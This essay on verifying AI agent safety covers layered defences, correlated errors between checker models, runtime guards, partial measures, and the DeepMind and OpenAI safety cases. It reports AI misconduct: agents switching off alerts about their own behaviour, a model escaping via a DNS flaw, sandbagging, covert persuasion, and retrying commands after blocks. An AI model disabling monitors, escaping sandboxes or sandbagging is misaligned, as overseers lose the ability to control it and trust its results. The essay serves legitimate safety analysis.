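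Suppose each of five layers can be fooled by one trick in 100, and an attack needs a separate trick for each layer. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded has to try about $10^{10}$ combinations. If error messages show which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, in about 100 attempts each, or 500 in total. The layers are statistically independent in both cases, but the error messages let the attacker succeed with 20 million times fewer attempts.

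The objection goes too far if it means that correlations never matter. An attacker who has to get past all five layers needs only one trick, rather than five, if the layers share a weakness. OscarD notes that layers can also delay an attack or reveal one in progress, which gives defenders time to respond. One commenter adds that safety engineers do not normally treat extra barriers as an excuse to make each one weaker. OscarD replies that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

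### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, as the hospital does when a second model reads the agent's commands. Ghanem warns that hiring a separate company to check an organisation's software can add little independence if both use the same model or models trained on the same public text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture, or are individually accurate. When one model checks another, a more accurate checker therefore misses fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those it misses may be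 ones the first model also makes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If three forecasters have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, and at a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

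Some of that correlation may not come from the models, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from other research, which may not have used comparable questions. Removing the questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers far more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared every run of one model with every run of the other. Among comparisons where at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5% down to 2.1% across four example pairs. A low figure may just mean that one model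 is right much more often than the other, but the spread is a good reason to measure a particular pair before relying on it.

Ghanem suggests comparing how often the checking model misses flaws that the first model produced with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If the hospital's second model misses 30% of the agent's own dangerous commands and 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 3, and joint failures are three times as common as independence predicts. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to detect as ordinary ones. If they are too obvious, the ratio will be high even for an independent checker.

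All of these studies measured wrong answers to exam or forecasting questions. Failing to notice a command that would destroy a hospital's records is a different kind of error, and it could be more or less correlated between models. Ghanem likewise treats it as an untested hypothesis that models of the same origin will fail together when they build, defend and attack software.

### A second layer that might be perfect

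Littlewood and Rushby proposed a design that removes the need to estimate how strongly two layers' failures depend on each other. It pairs a complex layer, which engineers can only show to be reliable, with a layer so simple that it may never fail. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010) applied the idea to control systems that have to meet deadlines.

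For the complex layer, the assessor estimates the usual failure probability. For the simple layer, the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it would fail. Both layers can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{complex layer fails}) \times P(\text{simple layer is imperfect})$$

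Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because the simple layer either has a flaw or does not, whatever the input. An input that is hard for the complex layer therefore does not make a flaw more likely. The result is also cautious, because it assumes that a flawed simple layer fails whenever the complex one does.

Suppose tests show that the hospital's agent tries to damage the backups on at most one ticket in 10,000. A permission check is designed to block every command that affects the backups, and a proof and a careful review leave a 1% chance that it has a flaw. The chance of losing the backups on a given ticket is then at most one in a million. The hospital needs about 30,000 clean tickets to support the one-in-10,000 figure, but it would need three million to support one in a million by testing alone.

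The benefit is even larger over many years. If two ordinary layers failed together on one ticket in a million, independently for each ticket, the chance of at least one loss in a million tickets would be 63%. With the permission check, the chance is at most 1% however many tickets arrive, because there is a 99% chance that the check has no flaw and, as in the supervolcano example, this uncertainty does not accumulate with each ticket.

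Such a claim is believable only if the simple layer is very simple. In Burns and Littlewood's design, it contains only the critical functions and avoids processor features that make timing hard to predict. The engineers calculate the longest time each task could take instead of relying on the longest time they have measured. The claim can still be wrong, for example if the processor's manual lists the wrong delay for an instruction.

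Harm must also require both layers to fail. A check that can block commands meets this condition if blocking them is safe. If a patient's treatment depended on the agent acting in time, a check that wrongly blocked the agent could cause harm even if the agent worked correctly. The complex layer must have no way to alter or bypass the simple one, which is a serious concern after OpenAI's agents switched off alerts about their own behaviour.

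The requirements also have to be right. If engineers set a deadline too late for stable flight, both layers can meet it and the aircraft can still go out of control. Burns and Littlewood treat that as a failure of the requirements and leave it out of their calculation. The hospital runs the same risk if someone has moved the backups.

The last difficulty is that the assessor's two estimates may depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hospital has described its backup system correctly. If the description is right, the agent fails once in 10,000 tickets and the check has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If it is wrong, the agent fails once in 100 and the check has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Averaging each estimate across the two cases and then multiplying the averages gives a risk of about 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the estimates within each case and then averaging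 gives about 50 in 100,000, roughly eight times as much. Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates can be independent for deadlines, because engineers analyse the timing of the two layers in different ways. An assessor of an AI system would need a new argument for independence, especially where both estimates rely on the same specification.

A second language model would not qualify as the simple layer. It may catch most dangerous commands, but nobody can credibly argue that it will never miss one. Its probability of being imperfect is therefore close to 1, so including it in the formula makes almost no difference to the hospital's calculated risk.

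## Partial measures that reduce what must be verified

With the hospital's permission check in place, the agent can still reset the wrong password or restart the wrong server, but it can't touch the backups. The check is a *partial measure*, a protection that removes some routes to harm or limits the damage without making the system safe in every case. Engineers like such measures because a claim about the measure usually covers much less than a claim about everything the agent may do.

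| Measure | At the hospital | What someone must now verify |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the deployment domain | The agent handles only password resets and printer faults | Its behaviour on those tickets, and the filter that turns other tickets away |
| Restrict tools and permissions | The agent's account cannot write to the backup disk | That no other account, tool or setting gives it access |
| Make actions reversible | Deleted files stay in a separate store for 30 days | That staff notice in time and can restore the files |
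| Cap the damage | The agent can delete at most one file a minute | That the limit holds and staff can stop the agent quickly |
| Add a runtime monitor | A check blocks every command that would change the backups | That the check has correct information and blocking is safe |

### Fewer tasks and fewer permissions

A narrow domain makes hazards easier to list. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an assessor can predict many hazards of a single-purpose system from its function, whereas the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on every use people might find for it. A medical advice system, for example, does not need to send its language model questions about making chemical weapons, and its developers can make that impossible.

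The developers then have to verify that the system recognises when a task is outside its domain. Suppose 2% of the hospital's tickets fall outside the permitted tasks, and the agent would fail on 5% of those but on only 0.01% of the rest. Without a filter, it fails on about 1.1 tickets in 1,000. A filter that turns away 99% of the outside tickets cuts this to about 0.11 in 1,000. Testing the filter on 300 outside tickets without a miss is enough to support the 99% figure. The gain is smaller if the tickets the filter misses are the ones the agent handles worst.

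Sometimes it is easier to simplify a system's task than to verify that it can do the original one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated machine perception to avoid cars and pedestrians.

Permissions limit what an agent can do on the tickets it receives. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened network restrictions and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights a program holds whether or not its current task needs them. But the model whose escape led OpenAI to pause training in September still got limited internet access. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, it used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.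 The claim that the model could not reach the internet was false, even though it is far narrower than the claim that the model behaves well.

An engineer also has to check the combined permissions of all copies of an agent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, warn that many copies, each with narrow rights, may together have nearly administrator rights over a whole network. If the copies can exchange messages, they could coordinate to do things that no single copy could.

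### Undoing damage and limiting it

Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of deleting the patient records is at most 1 in 10,000 per ticket. If staff also carry out 300 trial restorations without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a restoration failing is at most 1%. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, which puts the chance of a lasting loss at no more than one in a million per ticket. As with the permission check, establishing this limit takes far fewer tests than it would from clean tickets alone.

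The staff must practise restoring records after the kind of deletion the agent would cause. If the agent wipes the records together with the index needed to restore them, restorations will fail much more often than they did in the trials. Other actions cannot be undone. Once the agent has emailed a patient's file to a stranger, the hospital can only ask the stranger to delete it, so the hospital would have to review outgoing messages before they are sent.

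Bloomfield and Rushby count recovery after a failure as a form of resilience and consider it useful where people can accept some failures and learn from them. They do not think it applies directly to irreversible or existential harm, though the same techniques could detect near misses before a system becomes that dangerous.

The limit on the damage an agent can do depends on how fast it can act and how fast people can stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, Help Net Security reports. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A central control can then stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, IT之家 reports. If each stage takes the full time allowed, an agent that deletes ten files a second will delete about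 36,000 before it is stopped, while an agent limited to one file a minute will delete about 60.

The hospital would therefore gain much more from the rate limit than from a faster stop button. But counting files is a poor way to cap damage if one of them contains the only key to the encrypted backups.

### Guards with and without machine perception

A runtime monitor, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a *guard*, checks a system's behaviour against a stated property while the system runs, and intervenes if the check fails. In their example, AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system works out the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. Engineers have to verify the navigation, the override and the assumption that the airspace is safe, but not the AI, however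 it flies the aircraft.

A guard for a self-driving car is harder to verify because it needs accurate information about where the pedestrians are. Its rules about speed and braking distance may be correct, but the information it applies them to usually comes from machine learning. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never established her path. A guard relying on that software's output would have had no path to check, even if the guard itself had no flaws.

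Engineers can avoid machine learning by giving the guard a simpler task, such as braking when radar detects something ahead, but this leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A simple guard may also brake hard for something harmless, such as a cardboard box.

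One proposal is to put a second AI system between a car's main one and its emergency brake. The second system would treat a box in the road as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early. Engineers would need only modest confidence in it, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. Developers could also build several simple guards, such as one for traffic and one for motorways, but would then have to verify the detector that chooses between them.

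The hospital's permission check resembles the aircraft's guard because the computer can determine exactly which disk a command will change. A guard against "commands that harm patient care" resembles the car's because it has to assess how a command will affect the hospital. OpenAI's monitoring is closer to the car's guard. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. Such monitors may catch many failures, but nobody can verify them as thoroughly as a rule about disks.

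### When harm takes another route

Suppose ten commands would each wipe the backups, and a check blocks nine of them. The check prevents 90% of the losses if an agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the ten commands, but only 50% if half of the mistakes involve the unblocked command.

An agent that keeps trying can erase even that benefit. When told to free up disk space, it may respond to a blocked command by trying another. If it picks at random from the commands it has not yet tried, the chance that it wipes the backups is 10% with one attempt, 50% with five and 100% with ten. The agent can do this without any destructive goal, just by searching for a command that frees the disk. Training can have the same effect over many runs, by strengthening whichever method still earns a reward. The hospital keeps the full 90% reduction on a ticket if it stops the agent after the first blocked command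 and has a person look at the ticket.

For deliberate attacks, let $b$ be the share of attacks that used the blocked routes, $s$ the share of those attackers who switch to an open route, and $q$ their chance of success there relative to before. The remaining risk, as a share of the original, is

$$(1-b) + b\,s\,q$$

| Response when $b$ = 90% | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 10% | 90% |
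| All switch, and succeed a fifth as often | 28% | 72% |
| Half switch, and succeed as often as before | 55% | 45% |
| All switch, and succeed as often as before | 100% | 0% |

A defender who knows only that 90% of the routes are closed can't tell how much safer the system is. Closing them may still be worthwhile, especially if the remaining routes are slow or easy to monitor.

Preventing a harmful outcome directly is better than blocking each route to it. For example, storage that accepts each file once and refuses later changes blocks every command that would alter a stored file, including commands nobody has thought of. Verification then covers the storage system and the list of people who can override it, rather than every possible command. OpenAI recommends such storage for records of what its agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.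 An attacker could still corrupt the files before they reach the storage.

### False confidence

A partial measure may lead people to take more risks. If the permission check cuts the chance of losing the backups on each ticket to a tenth of what it was, but the reassured hospital sends the agent twenty times as many tickets, it should expect twice as many losses as before. If the hospital keeps the same number of tickets but dismisses a technician who used to stop nine in ten bad deletions, it should expect as many losses as it had before the check.

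Barrett and colleagues describe how this could happen in an AI company. Teams first give a model small jobs such as unit tests and documentation. As its record grows, they give it more freedom and check less of its work, until nobody understands the code well enough to notice a serious mistake. Barrett and colleagues consider this highly plausible without strong controls, and say similar drift is well documented in industries with decades of safety experience. Their account supports the objection, but they do not measure how often the added risk from wider use outweighs the protection that encouraged it.

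People may also trust human approval too much. For example, a hospital could be wrong to count on its technician to reject every bad request. In one of Google DeepMind's evaluations, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

Safety measures can also come with more caution. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow the release of models. This is the company's own account, written after several public incidents, and one company's behaviour under pressure does not show what others will do.

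It is better for a hospital to limit total expected losses than losses per ticket, because it then has to justify every increase in use. It can also count how often the check blocks a command. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such *safety performance indicators*. For a self-driving car, one might be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. These near misses hurt nobody, but frequent ones suggest that something is wrong. A hospital that counts only lost backups will see zeros and may conclude that the agent is safe, even if the check is blocking 40 commands a month.

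### A safety case built on inability

Developers can use a *safety case* to set out what their measures are supposed to achieve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones and supports those with evidence. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

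In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
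2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm, whatever its aims are.

A model that is unable to hide its actions can't hide them on any input, including inputs no tester has tried, so nobody has to establish what it would do in every situation. But the evidence that it is unable to hide them still comes from a limited set of tasks.

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

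For the second premise, DeepMind ran five evaluations of Gemini's stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity to act against its instructions, remove the traces and escape later detection. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor missed it. The others tested long-term strategic rule-breaking, behaviour under patterns of oversight and the ability to sway a person's decision. Eleven further evaluations tested situational awareness. In nine, the model had to notice that it could not complete its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. DeepMind concluded that Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks.

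Two missing abilities give the argument some redundancy. If an assessor is 80% sure that each ability is missing, and the two are independent, the assessor can be 96% sure that at least one is missing. But the model might have *sandbagged* (deliberately done badly) on both sets of tests. If there is a 10% chance that it did, and a model that sandbagged would have both abilities, the assessor can be at most 90% sure that at least one is missing. Evaluation awareness would make this common-cause failure in the evidence more likely.

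### What the external reviewers disputed

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on the case. They use two accidents to dispute the first premise. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated two billion dollars or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. In each case, a person or program with privileged access made one harmful change without needing stealth, and the normal controls failed to stop it.

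DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above one billion dollars. Knight Capital's loss was not severe by that standard, so only the CrowdStrike example qualifies as severe. The CrowdStrike example would not clearly qualify under DeepMind's description elsewhere, which requires significant harm to humanity. Both examples were also accidents, while most of DeepMind's argument concerns scheming. They still weaken the comparison with employees, because a misaligned model could submit a similar change on purpose and would have to pass only one review.

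The reviewers also argue that a deployed system may need less ability than the premise assumes. Its instructions and stored memory can supply facts it could not have discovered itself, and the software around it can combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence. They divide such a system into eleven components, including its memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and say that DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

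They find the evidence for the second premise weaker than the number of evaluations suggests. They count about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tasks, because nine of the eleven test the same thing. A model could also fail these tasks because it was bad at using tools, or because it understood its situation but did not act on it. Of the five stealth evaluations, they think only the tests of covering tracks and evading a monitor give the premise meaningful support. Overall, they judge that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities these tasks measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

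More generally, the reviewers hold that behavioural tests of a black box cannot alone justify a decision where severe harm is possible. They cite a typical target of about $10^{-9}$, which Butler and Finelli found too low to confirm by testing. Their view does not independently confirm Bloomfield and Rushby's position, because Robin Bloomfield is one of the reviewers and they cite his work with Rushby for the point. Bloomfield and Rushby also call it speculative to assign such figures to AI. However, the objection does not depend on the exact number, because a model that fails sixteen kinds of task may succeed with better tools, a longer memory or a different prompt.

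The reviewers want evidence about the organisation as well as the model. They ask who controls updates, whether a model could tamper with the software that evaluates it, and who can stop a release under commercial pressure. They also note that DeepMind limited the case to immediate successors within four months, while its developers were working to overcome the limits in planning and awareness on which the case depends. A case based on what a model cannot do can stop holding when developers improve the model's abilities.

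DeepMind had anticipated many of these objections. It listed reasons the case might fail, including AI working faster than its overseers, economic pressure to weaken oversight, sandbagging, and sparse, noisy human comparison data. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

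The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. If it was research, some of the missing documents are less troubling. The reviewers described the gaps as typical of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

### Safety cases for training runs

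OpenAI extended the idea to training in September 2026, after its agents had caused harm before any public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

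OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking a run. They should also use versions of the model from the run to attack the sandbox, after checking that this is safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, any one of them should be able to veto the run, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

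OpenAI's guidelines meet part of the reviewers' demand for evidence about the organisation, since they give named people responsibility and the power to stop. They are less specific than DeepMind's case, because they list what future cases should contain, while DeepMind made a claim about one model that outsiders could attack with counter-examples. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

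DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities, but OpenAI could not argue this about hacking for Astra, because in August it had judged that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI instead has to show that its sandboxes and monitors will contain a model that may be able to attack them. It therefore has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and the strength of its evidence depends on how good those attempts are.
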